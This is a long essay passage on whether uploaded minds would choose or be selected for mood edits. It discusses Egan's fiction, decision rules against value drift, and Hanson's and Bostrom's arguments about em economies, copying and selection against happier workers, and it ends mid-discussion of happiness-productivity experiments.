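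Kate has lied to Peer. She moves to the city and leaves no version of herself behind, so one Peer lives with her and the other has lost her for good. The abandoned Peer returns to the skyscraper and builds a 15-minute loop. In each cycle he remembers that Kate has gone and that he made the loop to heal the pain. This doesn't bother him, and his thoughts soon wander back to exactly where they started. He used to take some comfort in knowing that his memory tricks only added things and never erased them. Now he has weakened his short-term memory so that he can't count the cycles, and has hidden from himself whether he ever arranged for them to stop.

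The Peer in the city has endless time, and at random intervals his exoself gives him a new passion. He has written more than 300 comic operas and proved new results in mathematics. His current passion is making table legs, and he has made 162,329 so far. Kate takes him to a meeting about whether to contact an intelligent species that has evolved in a simulated world. He once studied that world passionately, but now he grumbles that he could be making table legs. She tells him he could choose to be glad he came.

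### Mark's sliders

Mark, the narrator of *Reasons To Be Cheerful*, ends up with an upload's control over his tastes, though he is not an upload. At 12 he has a brain tumour that produces a natural opioid, and he is so happy that he comforts his parents about his own cancer. The treatment kills the tumour and the neurons that respond to the opioid, so he can't enjoy anything for the next 18 years.

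Surgeons then fill the dead parts of Mark's brain with an artificial network made by overlaying the brain records of 4,000 dead men. If one man had a connection from A to B and another had one from A to C, Mark gets both. The designers expect the rest of his brain to prune the network until it has his own tastes, but the network hardly changes after the fourth day. He finds all food delicious and every face beautiful, and he rates every piece of music at least 18 out of 20.

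His doctors offer to switch the network off or to let him set his own tastes with imaginary sliders at the bottom of his visual field. He moves a piece by Beethoven from 19 down to 10, and it no longer enthralls him. Over the following months he chooses to crave fruit rather than salty snacks, and to enjoy running, but not so much that he would fail to notice an injury. He keeps two rules he thinks he had as a child, not to deceive himself and not to hurt anyone.

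Love is harder, because the 4,000 men loved such different women and men that nobody stands out to Mark. He turns his interest in people down to three or four for a week, then slowly turns it up in front of a stranger in the bookshop where he works. The higher he sets it, the more he wants to raise it, but he keeps to limits he set in advance. The stranger, Julia, goes out with him for some weeks. When he tells her how he came to choose her, she is kind about it, but she leaves him by the next evening. He could make himself happy about this in seconds, but he leaves the controls alone and sits on the floor crying while his dinner burns.

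### Judging an edit by present values

Why might Mark have been right to leave the sliders alone, and Peer wrong to build his loop? A simple decision rule helps to answer this. A person should accept an edit only if her present values rank the life she would have after it above the life she would have without it. If V(life) is how good a life is by her present standards, she accepts only when

V(life with the edit) > V(life without it)

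If she doesn't know how the two lives would go, she compares the average of V for each life, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. She uses the same V for both, so how pleased she would be after the edit counts only to the extent that she now cares about being pleased.

Three uploads could face the choice Peer had after Kate left. They could miss her for months or delete the sorrow along with the need for company.

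An upload who values only pleasure accepts an edit if she expects it to raise her total pleasure. She has no objection to false memories. She might hesitate over the loop, because 15 minutes repeated exactly may contain only 15 minutes' worth of pleasure however often the computer runs it. Peer suspects that one cycle would be as good as a thousand. She might also edit away her own hedonism. If people who love their friends for their own sake turn out to enjoy life more than people who think only about pleasure, she should become someone who loves her friends that way.

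Whether an upload who values satisfied desires has reason to edit them depends on what exactly she values. If she wants Kate back, deleting the wish won't bring Kate back, and it helps her only if the sorrow was also getting in the way of other things she wants. But if she values having satisfied desires, whatever they are for, Peer's life in the city is close to ideal. Her exoself could give her a wish every morning for something she will have by the evening.

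An upload who values truth and friendship as well as pleasure might soften her grief enough to sleep and work, but she would refuse the false memories. She would probably also refuse to delete her need for company, because without it she would have little reason to look for new friends. Some choices would be harder, since a large enough relief might justify a small loss of friendship, and she would have to decide how much friendship to give up for how much relief.

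The rule works badly for someone whose values are missing. When Mark first used the sliders, he had no musical taste to help him judge whether he should love Beethoven, so he had to rely on the values he did have, such as health, honesty and the wish to love one person. The rule is also easy to cheat. Someone who wanted to say yes could first load a mood in which everything seems like a good idea, and Peer's "clarity" may have been such a mood. An upload should therefore judge by the values she held before any temporary edit.

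### The murder pill

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, has illustrated the rule with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die, and he knows that he would kill them if he took it. He would be glad afterward that he had taken it, but that doesn't change his decision.

Scott Alexander made the offer more tempting in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, so he accepts. Then he gets the same offer again, and he minds a little less. If he keeps accepting, he ends up a rich murderer, which he would not have agreed to at the start for any sum.

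Mood edits could lead to the same kind of drift. In a made-up example, Ines spends ten evenings a month with friends, and someone offers her four edits, one after another. Each edit makes her enjoy her time alone more, which is worth three points to her, but also makes her see less of her friends and care less about seeing them.

| Edit | Gain | Evenings lost | Worth of an evening to Ines when she decides | Cost by her values at the time | Cost by her original values |
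|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 8 |

Each time, she would lose less than three points by her current values, so she accepts. After the fourth edit she never sees her friends. By her original values, she has gained 12 points and lost 20.

Her mistake was to judge each edit as if it were the last, when the first would lead her to accept the later ones. If she had foreseen the whole chain, she would have refused the first edit, although on its own it would have left her a point better off. If she started looking ahead only after two edits, she would see that the last two offer a gain of 6 and a loss of 0.9 × 7, or 6.3, and she would stop. But by her original values, the second edit would already have cancelled the benefit of the first.

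Alexander suggests that Gandhi choose a stopping point in advance and bind himself to it, as Mark did with his limits. Ines could then take the first edit and keep her one point. A guardian copy made before the first edit could also stop her there if it judged the total change so far. It would approve the first edit and see nothing to gain from the second.

### Grief for a friend

After being abandoned, Peer is cheerful about losing the person he loved most. Many people would call this wrong even if it does him no harm, because, like Nozick, they think feelings should fit the facts. Yudkowsky gives a milder example in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). A futurist had predicted that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky replied that such pills were probably possible, but that he would not take them. Someone who took one would feel triumphant about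 a discovery that nobody had made.

Unedited people don't always meet this standard either. Psychologists have found that many widows and widowers recover sooner than they expected to. In *Love and Death* (2007), the philosopher Dan Moller argues that this resilience spares people pain but is partly regrettable because it dulls their sense of what they have lost. If he is right, some uploads would have a reason to edit themselves to grieve more.

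The best reply is that someone whose mood is generally high can still have feelings that fit the facts. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) defends enhancements that would take people well beyond present human limits. Bostrom defines emotional capacity as the capacity both to enjoy life and to respond to events and other people with appropriate feelings. By this definition, an edit that made someone cheerful at a friend's funeral would not improve her emotions just because it felt pleasant. The person he imagines enjoys nearly every day, but can still be angry when anger is justified, and feels for people who suffer misfortune.

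An edit can also make feelings fit the facts better. During his 18 bad years, Mark knew his despair was "utterly disconnected from anything real". He thought even a life of misery would be a triumph if he could be sure the misery always had a reason. But a feeling that fits the facts can still be worth reducing. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish whether an emotion fits its object from whether it is good to feel it. Grief may fit the death of a friend and still do great harm if it keeps someone from eating.

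The idea that feelings should fit the facts is a strong reason to refuse Peer's loop but a weak reason to refuse a higher baseline mood. Edits that shorten grief fall in between. If a year of mourning fits the loss of a close friend, it is hard to say why nine months wouldn't.

### Whose feelings are they?

Mark worries that even if he had the sliders removed, he could never forget where his feelings had come from. Many people would have the same worry about an edited mood. They want their feelings to be authentic, and a feeling they have set by hand may not seem like their own.

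One reply is that nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that set an ordinary person's mood. Mark reaches a similar conclusion while watching his father. He already carries his parents and millions of ancestors in his head, so he wonders what difference another 4,000 men can make. In one respect his tastes are more his own than most people's are, because he chose them. The philosopher David DeGrazia, whom Bostrom cites, argues that a person can deliberately change herself and remain authentic, and that such objections to enhancement largely fail.

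Bostrom also distinguishes goods that depend on how we get them from goods that don't. An Olympic medal loses its value if the winner cheated, but health is worth having however a patient gets it. Moods seem to include both kinds. General cheerfulness is more like health, while the satisfaction of finishing a book is like the medal, because it is satisfaction at having done something. An edit that gave someone that satisfaction without the book would be a cheat.

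These replies don't help someone who wants feelings she hasn't arranged. By the decision rule, that is a good reason to refuse, but refusing may not get her what she wants. When Mark lets his grief run its course, he knows he could have stopped it, so in a sense he has chosen it. Once mood edits are available, an upload who stays sad has to some extent decided to, and other people may hold her responsible for it. When Kate tells Peer that he could choose to be glad, she implies that his complaint doesn't count because he could get rid of it himself. A friend who is tired of hearing about someone's troubles could dismiss them in the same way.

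### Table legs and tic-tac-toe

Peer works with enormous energy, but he no longer has any reason of his own to prefer mathematics to carpentry. His problem differs from the common worry that a contented upload would stop doing anything.

Yudkowsky discusses the table legs in *Complex Novelty* (2008) and calls the passage "utterly horrifying". The essay belongs to a series on what he calls fun theory, which asks what would keep a very long life worth living, and he describes the series as a reply to Egan. He could imagine carving one table leg if it taught him something, but not 162,329. Someone who edits herself to find this fascinating, he says, might as well edit herself to enjoy tic-tac-toe. He would rather people kept looking for things they had not yet learned, and became more intelligent at a pace that let them take on harder ones. In another essay in the series, *High Challenge*, he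 argues that people want to do things as well as to have done them. (A computer game with a button that won it immediately would not be much fun.)

Most people value something besides pleasure, and by the decision rule that is enough reason for them to refuse to live like Peer. A hedonist can reply that Peer enjoys table legs as much as he enjoyed mathematics, and that nobody is worse off. Yudkowsky's horror will not persuade her, because it depends on valuing something other than pleasure.

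Peer's edits changed what he enjoyed, but an edit could instead make a person enjoy her existing interests more, so his case is not a reason to refuse a better mood. Mark's first weeks at home illustrate a risk of that kind of edit. He wanted to learn everything and had limitless energy for it, but he couldn't bring himself to give up nine-tenths of his interests, as a career would require. To choose, he needed to like some things much less than others. An edit that makes everything more enjoyable has to preserve those differences, as David Pearce's gradients of wellbeing would.

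In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom imagines a world where nobody needs human effort, so motivated people would have nothing left to achieve. Even study would be pointless if a machine could add the knowledge directly to a person's brain. He suggests that intense pleasure and experiences of beauty might make up for a shortage of meaning. Machines could also set people absorbing challenges, which he calls artificial purpose, and loving and appreciating what is good might be enough to make a life meaningful. In his review of the book, Matthew Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh these goods against one another. An upload who values several things would face this problem in practice, since she can't apply the decision rule to a large edit without deciding how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of purpose.

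### Staying the same person

Near the end of *Permutation City*, Paul Durham, who created the city, no longer wants to live. He edits himself and becomes curious and cheerful. His companion Maria can't tell whether he has cured his despair or died and left her with someone new who has his memories. If he has died, the edit did him no good, however happy his successor is.

Bostrom discusses the problem with an imaginary man called Joe Bloggs. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than Bloggs, but it doesn't follow that Bloggs would benefit from turning into Haydn, because he would have to lose his memories, his goals and his whole personality on the way. Most enhancements would not require this. Bostrom thinks the case for saying that a person survives a change is strongest when it meets these conditions:

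- it adds or improves capacities without removing old ones;
- it happens gradually;
- she freely and competently chooses every step;
- she can still use her old capacities from time to time;
- she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires;
- she keeps many of her relationships;
- the change fits the story she tells about her own life.

He doesn't insist on all of them. After all, an adult is very different from the baby she once was, and nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune. He argues that we should judge technological changes no more strictly than emigration, a new career or a religious conversion.

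A small rise in baseline mood could meet all of these conditions. Peer's loop cuts him off from everyone he knows and damages his memory. Durham's change is sudden, and a man in despair may not be competent to choose it. But the conditions protect less well against gradual drift. Ines makes her four edits slowly and chooses each one freely, yet she still ends up without friends. Only the conditions about her desires and relationships could alert her, and she could easily overlook them while she is losing one or two evenings a month.

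Comparing an edit with growing up also leaves out the promises adults make. Bostrom accepts, as a special case, that if Mr Bloggs is deeply committed to his wife and she badly wants him not to change so radically, the change could be bad for him overall even if it improved his abilities. Many uploads would have partners and friends who liked them as they were, but people seldom promise their friends that they won't become more cheerful.

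### Feelings nobody has had

To apply the decision rule, an upload must compare two lives, and she may have no idea what one of them would feel like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines people deciding whether to become vampires. Their friends who have done it say it is wonderful, but those friends now have vampires' tastes. A person can't know what being a vampire is like until she has changed, and by then she may care about different things.

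If being unable to imagine an experience were a good reason to refuse it, Mark should have refused his operation. The only happiness he could picture was a memory of running as a child, and he could no more imagine ordinary love and work than life in 26 dimensions. Bostrom similarly points out that children can't understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. Adults may be in the same position with emotions that no human brain can yet produce.

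He suggests relying where possible on people who have had the experience. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than live with paraplegia, yet most people with paraplegia find their lives worth living. But a mood edit might act directly on the parts of the brain we use to judge whether life is good, which paraplegia doesn't do. Bostrom claims that the people best placed to judge support longer health and better thinking, but he doesn't extend the claim to emotion.

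Ines could partly solve the problem by trying the edit on a copy, provided she judged it by what the copy did and not by how enthusiastic the copy was. She would learn how the edit affects everything she values except the feeling itself, so a trial would be more useful to an upload who cares about truth and friendship than to one who cares only about pleasure. If the edit is small, she doesn't have to guess at the feeling either, because she has already had plenty of evenings that she rated at seven.

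### A rise of one point

If Ines raised her baseline from six to seven, she could still grieve for a friend, get bored with dull contracts and remember who she was. So the objections about fitting feelings, motivation, identity and unknown experiences don't justify refusing every mood edit. They count heavily against Peer's loop and his random passions, and somewhat against a rise of six points, which would take her beyond anything a human has felt. They would also count against a one-point rise if it worked crudely, for example by making her care less about bad news.

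Authenticity is different because it gives an upload who wants feelings she has not arranged a reason to refuse every mood edit, however small and well tested. But this reason depends on her values, so it is no argument against Ines, who may not share them. Even someone who shares them may care more about something else. Mark found it abhorrent to set his feelings by hand, but he preferred it to living as he had for 18 years, without any pleasure.

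## Robin Hanson's upload economy and selection against happier copies

If Ines raises her baseline from six to seven, one upload feels better. Whether most uploads come to feel that way also depends on how often she is copied compared with a translator who refused the edit. Robin Hanson worked out the economics of copying in 1994, in the article that compares uploading to porting a program. The point about selection in the 2014 LessWrong exchange rests on his argument.

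### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care either way about having copies of herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her husband and her possessions, and the copy would start with only her skills and memories. She agrees if she expects the copy to find life worth living, which depends on whether it can earn enough for some minimum standard of living. If legal work pays more than that minimum, the copy could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

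When an uploaded lawyer agrees to be copied, each copy competes with the existing lawyers, so pay falls. She keeps agreeing to more copies as long as pay stays above her minimum. Other lawyers may refuse to copy themselves, but that won't keep pay up unless the willing ones also hold back. Eventually pay drops to about the lowest level that any capable lawyer will accept for a copy. By then a large fraction of all lawyers are copies of her, and many of the others have lost their jobs. The same can happen in a trade that no upload has learned, because investors can lend one upload the cost of her training and then copy her.

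Hanson considered two things that might stop wages from falling. One was people's values, since few people today would want to live on a subsistence wage or make copies who would. He thought this limit would not last, because the few who didn't mind would supply most of the copies. Selection would favour capable people who accept low wages and "value life even when life is hard". Investors would speed this up by looking for such people from the start, since these people would be the most likely to repay their loans. The other limit was subsistence itself, the wage below which a worker would produce too little to pay her costs.

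Hanson expected the most successful uploads to be those who spent their money on whatever brought their line of copies the highest long-term return. That could include leisure, if it paid for itself, but not "frills". Uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would lose out, and so eventually would those who copied themselves for fun until their numbers outgrew their income. He therefore did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible.

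Hanson's own example suggests one way a better mood could give copies a competitive advantage. Suppose hardware costs $10 a day and the lawyer would not find life worth living on less than $14. If a mood edit made her content with $11, her edited copies would keep multiplying after the unedited ones stopped, even though both drafted contracts equally well. The advantage is limited because nobody can live on less than the hardware costs. A lawyer who wanted to stay alive even without enjoying life would have the same advantage.

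### Twelve-hour days

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* develops the same argument in much more detail. It assumes that engineers will understand emulated brains, or ems, too poorly to reorganise them, and will have only "a limited set of tweaks". Once 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks are available, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. Ems might work 12 hours in each day of their own time. They would have low incomes but live in comfort, since they could spend their free time in beautiful virtual places and need never be hungry, ill or dirty.

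In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson predicts that most ems will be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs, and that they will be workaholics who love their work. He expects them to be happier and less neurotic than people today. Most of this comes from choosing whom to copy, which requires no mood editing. Ems who become depressed or lovesick may not get treatment either, because it could be easier to restore a version saved before the trouble began.

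How much such an em could spend on feeling better depends on how far her wages exceed subsistence. Peter McCluskey asked in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* whether the margin would be 1% or 50%. A commenter on the review guesses that 10% would be typical. The commenter is probably Hanson, since he says that he himself should have been clearer about this. In Overcoming Bias' *4 Age of Em Web Reviews*, Hanson made a guess about productivity instead. A worker near the top of the range in the United States today is about twice as productive as one near the bottom, and he thought this ratio might shrink to 1.1 or 1.2 among ems. That might leave the typical em about two hours a day to spend as she liked, and he expected most ems to spend them competing for status.

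An em who earns 10% more than she needs in a 12-hour day could stop work about 65 minutes early and still pay her costs. With a margin of 20%, she could stop two hours early. A mood edit that lowered her output by 1% would use about seven minutes of that free time, and many people would gladly give up that much to feel better all day. So the typical em could have the edit and still pay her costs. But an em who went without it could spend the extra earnings on more copies.

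### Five hundred rounds of copying

The selection objection is that an edit that lowers output even slightly will become rarer with every round of copying. This assumes that edited and unedited copies compete for the same work, that each new copy inherits the edit or the lack of it, and that copies that produce more are copied more.

Imagine equal numbers of edited and unedited Ineses, who all spend everything they earn on hardware for themselves and for more copies. If the edited ones produce 1% less, they can buy 1% less hardware, so after one round there are 99 of them for every 100 unedited ones. If s is the disadvantage per round, then after n rounds the ratio of edited to unedited copies is

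starting ratio × (1 − s)ⁿ

| Effect of the edit on output | Ratio after 500 rounds, compared with the start | Edited share, if it began at half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% lower | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% lower | 0.61 | 38% |
| None | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1% higher | 1.65 | 62% |
| 1% higher | 145 | 99.3% |

A 1% disadvantage halves the ratio of edited to unedited copies about every 69 rounds. A 0.1% disadvantage takes ten times as long to do so, so making the disadvantage smaller only delays the edit's disappearance. An edit that raises output spreads in the same way. If one in 1,000 copies of Ines began with an edit that made her 1% more productive, about 13% would have it after 500 rounds, and more than half after 700.

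Output has to include everything that affects what an employer gets for the money, including errors, quarrels and breakdowns. If two ems in every 100 break down halfway through their careers, the group loses about 1% of its total output. An edit that prevented the breakdowns but made everyone 1% slower would leave total output roughly unchanged, although it would look like a loss in a trial that measured only speed.

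Employers may not need 500 rounds. A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em* points out that a company would have no reason to turn down an em who does the same work with 10% less processing power. A small improvement to one em could therefore let its copies take over a whole industry. A company that needs a million translators could test both versions of Ines and order copies of only the better one.

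The company would have to know which version was more productive, though. If the monthly output of individual copies has a standard deviation of 10%, then by the formula from Ines's mood trial, detecting a difference of 1% would take 1,600 copies in each group, and detecting one of 0.1% would take 160,000. A company with a million translators could run the larger test in a month of the translators' time, while one with 50 would probably never notice the difference.

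Whether selection favors an edit that makes ems happier depends on whether the edit raises or lowers their output, and by how much. Hanson's economics can't settle either point. *The Age of Em* says that productive people are happier, but this may be because success makes people happy, in which case the edit would not make them more productive. If the edit had no effect on output, selection would neither favor it nor weed it out, and how common it became could depend on what the ems wanted.

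Selection also responds only to what ems do. An edit that made Ines want to translate would spread if it made her work harder, whether or not she enjoyed the work more. Berridge's rats pursued more food without liking it more, so a population selected for eagerness could be less happy than it looked.

### All work and no fun

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines a future in which almost everything people enjoy lowers output. People like jokes, games, love, art and conversation because a taste for such things helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but it might not help an upload do so. In the scenario he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the uploads that spread do nothing but intense, repetitive work. They may be conscious, but their lives contain little that gives life value. Bostrom offers the scenario to challenge the belief that evolution can be trusted to lead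 somewhere good, not as a prediction.

One reason for hope is that people dance, joke and write poetry partly to show off qualities that are hard to see directly, and uploads might need to do the same. Bostrom doubts it, because uploads don't have to attract a mate to reproduce, and an auditor could inspect a mind to confirm that it has the skills it claims. Even if uploads did show off, the displays might not be worth having, since some human displays consist of destroying property.

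Bostrom calls minds "eudaemonic" if they keep their consciousness and their interest in such activities. These minds might die out, or they might survive without falling in number while their share of the population and its wealth shrank towards zero. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the resources that went to other minds could have supported better lives.

The eudaemonic uploads could try to stop competitors from arising by checking every copy against the original before running it, which would catch random errors. But uploads would also change as they learned, aged and added new abilities, and preventing all such change would mean freezing society. Even without these changes, some of the first people to upload would probably be happy to give up leisure for more copies, and Bostrom sees no ethical way to remove them. In a footnote, he suggests that an upload who modifies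 herself could give a copy the power to reverse the changes, much as Ines did with her guardian. That might protect her own values, but it wouldn't stop a rival without a guardian from making more copies.

His main proposal is to change which traits are profitable by taxing the less valuable kinds of mind and subsidising the eudaemonic kind. For example, if half the ems in a city had a mood edit that lowered their output from 100 to 99, the city could take 0.5 from each unedited em and give 0.5 to each edited one, leaving them all with 99.5. Selection within the city would then no longer work against the edit.

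But a rival city where nobody has the edit averages 100. If both cities spend everything on copies, after 500 rounds the subsidized city's size relative to its rival has fallen to about 8% of what it was at the start. For this reason, Bostrom argues that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution in the long run. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code with a means of enforcement. He acknowledges that a singleton might also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

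The calculation assumes the cities are otherwise equal. A city with better courts or more loyal workers might easily gain more than the half a percent it spends on its subsidy. Its rival could copy the courts, but perhaps not the loyalty, if that came from the city letting its workers be happier. A small subsidy might therefore survive without a singleton, but a large one, such as six hours of leisure a day for everybody, probably wouldn't.

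### Scott Alexander's two edits

Scott Alexander thinks that editing would make selection much harsher. In Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he argues that if fiercely competing uploads could edit their own and one another's minds, they would lose everything that wasn't directly productive, including love, family, art and hobbies. He says he and Hanson have argued about this.

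Two years later, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* gave examples of the edits Alexander had in mind. One imitates a stimulant such as Adderall, which helps people concentrate. An em has no body to suffer side effects, so he sees no reason why employers wouldn't leave it on all the time. An em whose thoughts drifted away from her contracts would get a higher dose, until they could no longer drift.

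His other example is wireheading, which he expects nearly all ems to have once it takes a line of code instead of brain surgery. If ems controlled their own reward centres, he says, questions about leisure would become irrelevant. He thinks ems would be worse off than slaves if their bosses controlled those centres. Even if 99% of people found this horrifying, employers could copy the 1% who didn't mind.

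Alexander accepts that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to ems who are really happy working 18 hours a day. He objects because they would have lost most of what he values in people. An edit that made them enjoy life more would not answer this objection, and might make matters worse by removing their last reason to want anything else.

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that Alexander underestimates how useful ordinary human habits are. People who take breaks get more done, and a wandering mind can notice problems and opportunities that a focused one would miss. Workers who focus only on their tasks often lose out to those who also maintain relationships with colleagues, and love and sex can help hold relationships together. Because these habits arose by helping our ancestors compete, Hanson expects that adapting them will make more sense than removing them. He also finds it odd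 that Alexander, who has a demanding job and writes a great deal, sees so little value in people who mostly work.

Hanson puts numbers on the part of this argument about breaks. In a passage from the book that Slate Star Codex quotes, he writes that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% for each minute of work, and that rest restores about 1% a minute. The best schedule would therefore give about a tenth of the working day to breaks. In Overcoming Bias' *Age of Em Criticism*, Hanson again cites the research on breaks and vacations in response to Alexander's fear that ems would have no leisure.

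Hanson is persuasive about the early years of such an economy. A translator whose mind never wandered might fail to notice that clause 4 of a contract contradicts clause 19. But his argument only gives reason to expect leisure that makes ems more productive overall, and it doesn't show that they would enjoy it. If six minutes of staring at a wall restored Ines as well as six minutes of joking with a friend, selection would not favour joking. Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances.

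Alexander's case is no better supported. He shows that employers would want a perfectly focused em if she produced more, but he has no evidence that she would. Stimulants help people concentrate on their current task, which might be the wrong one.

Alexander's review also describes a way to improve ems' moods at work without editing them. One em takes a holiday every day. Each morning the company makes 1,000 copies of her, who work until the next morning and are then deleted. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and starts work in good spirits. The holidays take up only one of every 1,001 days the ems live through, or about 0.1% of their time, which is little enough for most employers to accept if the copies worked even slightly better. The copies' good spirits may be real, but almost none of these ems would ever have the holiday they remembered.

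### Conditions for selection

There may be plenty of time for 500 rounds of copying, but only if somebody compares the versions often. Hanson expects the em economy to double about once a month and the era to last a year or two. If a round means one doubling, two years contain 24 rounds, and an edit with a 1% disadvantage would still have 79% of its original ratio. But a typical em runs 1,000 times faster than a human. If employers chose which version to copy each morning in the ems' time, based on the previous day's work, 500 rounds would take 12 hours of human time. If they chose once a year in the ems' time, 500 rounds would take six months of human time.

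Moods must also pass from one copy to the next. At the moment of copying they do, far more reliably than from parent to child. But an unedited Ines can choose the edit later. Suppose the edit costs 1% of output and, in each round, a fraction u of the unedited copies decide to adopt it. If nobody gives it up, the edited share of the population settles at

u / 1%

If 0.5% of the unedited copies convert in each round, the edited share will stay at half the population, because new converts replace those lost to selection. If more than 1% convert, nearly everyone ends up with the edit. So uploads could keep a slightly disadvantageous edit common by continuing to choose it. But copies also inherit the willingness to choose it. If some uploads would never accept the edit, their copies avoid the 1% disadvantage and take over after many more rounds.

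Ines might avoid the problem by editing her mood only after work. If her employer makes each day's copies from an unedited version in an archive, her evening edits won't affect them. But this works only for ems who get evenings off, and Hanson predicts that at any one time most ems will be "spurs", copies that are made for a task lasting a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed.

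The argument also requires that uploads be free to copy themselves. Neerav Kingsland, another reviewer of the book, suggested that copying oneself might become taboo, like teenage pregnancy. Hanson answered that wages would still fall very low if as many uploads broke the taboo as there are pregnant teenagers. The arithmetic supports him, since a single willing upload that doubled its copies every month would have a billion after 30 months. Another reviewer, Peter St Onge, estimated that uploads' wages would be ten billion times subsistence because uploads would cost so little to run. Hanson thought St Onge had failed to imagine how little one more worker would be worth when there were so many.

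A cartel or a law could do more than a taboo. In 1994 Hanson suggested that some families of copies might decide centrally how many to make, to keep their prices up. That wouldn't help much if other families could do the same work. In *The Age of Em*, he accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying and keep wages higher, but thinks it would need a degree of surveillance that would be hard to manage.

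A fixed quota of copies would protect a mood edit that lowered productivity. Higher wages alone would not, since the more productive ems could still buy more copies. If the law allowed every clan, meaning all the copies of one original human, exactly a million members, a clan that produced 1% less would still have a million, and its members could decide among themselves how to feel. Inspectors would have to count copies and find hidden ones, but they would not have to judge which minds were eudaemonic, as they might under Bostrom's tax.

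Finally, the economy would have to keep needing uploads. Hanson said in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that after the em era "something else may happen, I know not what". Engineers might learn to redesign minds so thoroughly that nobody would choose between two versions of Ines, or other machines might do the work. Hanson assumes in his book that when ems arrive, artificial intelligence not based on them will be less than halfway to human ability. Alexander criticised this assumption in 2016 because Hanson relied on informal conversations with experts and set aside surveys in which researchers expected human-level AI within 50 years. The assumption looks even weaker now, because AI has advanced quickly while brain emulation has only got as far as the fly.

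If other software translated contracts for less than the cost of running Ines, no employer would copy her, edited or not. She would have to live on savings, the generosity of others or a legal right to computing power, and some uploads might have none of these. For uploads that had at least one, an edit that lowered their output by 1% would no longer reduce the number of their copies.

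## Nick Bostrom's emulation workers, whose moods their owners set

Hanson's contract lawyer agrees to every copy made of her, and presumably she could also refuse a mood edit. Bostrom (2014) considers an economy in which she could not refuse one. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage of his book *Superintelligence*, he asks whether typical uploads would suffer or enjoy working hard if nobody regulated the market for them.

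Bostrom warns against assuming that an upload would hate to work constantly and never see her family again just because most people would. He thinks it slightly more useful to ask how people feel now. In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, and they report many more pleasant feelings than unpleasant ones. But an upload's life would be very different. She might work much harder than people do today, but also be free of hunger, illness and bad smells.

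In Bostrom's view, these details mostly don't matter, because somebody could adjust her mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. In the economy he describes, investors want the highest return on their uploads, so they would choose whatever mood gets the most work done. To predict how uploads would feel, we would need to know which mood that is. Investors could also change moods much faster than selection could, because an owner who knew the most productive mood could give it to all his uploads in an afternoon.

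Bostrom describes a grim possibility and a happy one, and says we don't know whether either is true. In the grim version, cheerful people are prone to creative leaps and flights of fancy that most employers have no use for, and the best worker in most jobs might be a sullen or anxious one who thinks only about avoiding mistakes. He asks the reader to imagine running on a steep treadmill with aching muscles and a pounding heart, with the next break, death, more than 49 years away. In the happy version, the most productive state in most jobs is "joyful eagerness". Virtual scenery is cheap, so uploads work in mountaintop palaces or beside a lagoon, and they love what they do.

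### Cheerfulness as a signal

If people in most times and places have been at least moderately happy, perhaps moderate happiness helps minds like ours function. Owners would then have a reason to choose it for their workers. Bostrom finds this argument weak, because a mood that helped hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not help a modified upload in a virtual office.

He also suggests one reason the best mood might have changed. A cheerful person seems healthy, well liked and confident about the future, so cheerfulness may have made our ancestors more popular. Evolution could then have made people more cheerful than they needed to be for finding food or making tools. An owner who cared only about output would have no reason to preserve the extra cheerfulness unless it still impressed others.

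In 2004, Bostrom questioned whether uploads would still need to show off, and the same doubt applies to good moods. He observed that professional lenders already pay more attention to bank statements than to designer suits and Rolex watches. Similarly, a client who could read Ines's error rate and an auditor's report on her code would learn little more from her smile.

Even if cheerfulness still impressed clients, uploads might not need to feel cheerful to seem so. People find it tiring to fake good spirits all day, which helps make good spirits believable. But an owner might be able to edit an upload's voice and face so that she always seemed cheerful, without changing her feelings.

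Auditing could also work in an upload's favour. Some shoppers pay more for eggs from hens that live outdoors, and some clients might pay more for translations by uploads who enjoyed translating. If an auditor could confirm that the enjoyment was real, owners would have a reason to make sure their uploads enjoyed their work.

### Comedy, snacks and sums

Cheerfulness seems to help people work, not just impress others. In *Happiness and Productivity*, Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015) found that people did about 12% more work after the researchers made them happier, even though they had no observers to impress.

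A briefing by Sgroi (2015) with the same title describes the four experiments, in which more than 700 people took part at the University of Warwick. In the largest of the first three, some of the 276 students watched ten minutes of comedy sketches, while the others watched a calm film or nothing. They all then had ten minutes to add up sets of five two-digit numbers, and were paid for correct answers. The students who watched the comedy got over 10% more sums right. They attempted more sums, but the proportion they got right did not rise significantly, so happiness seems to have increased their effort rather than their precision.

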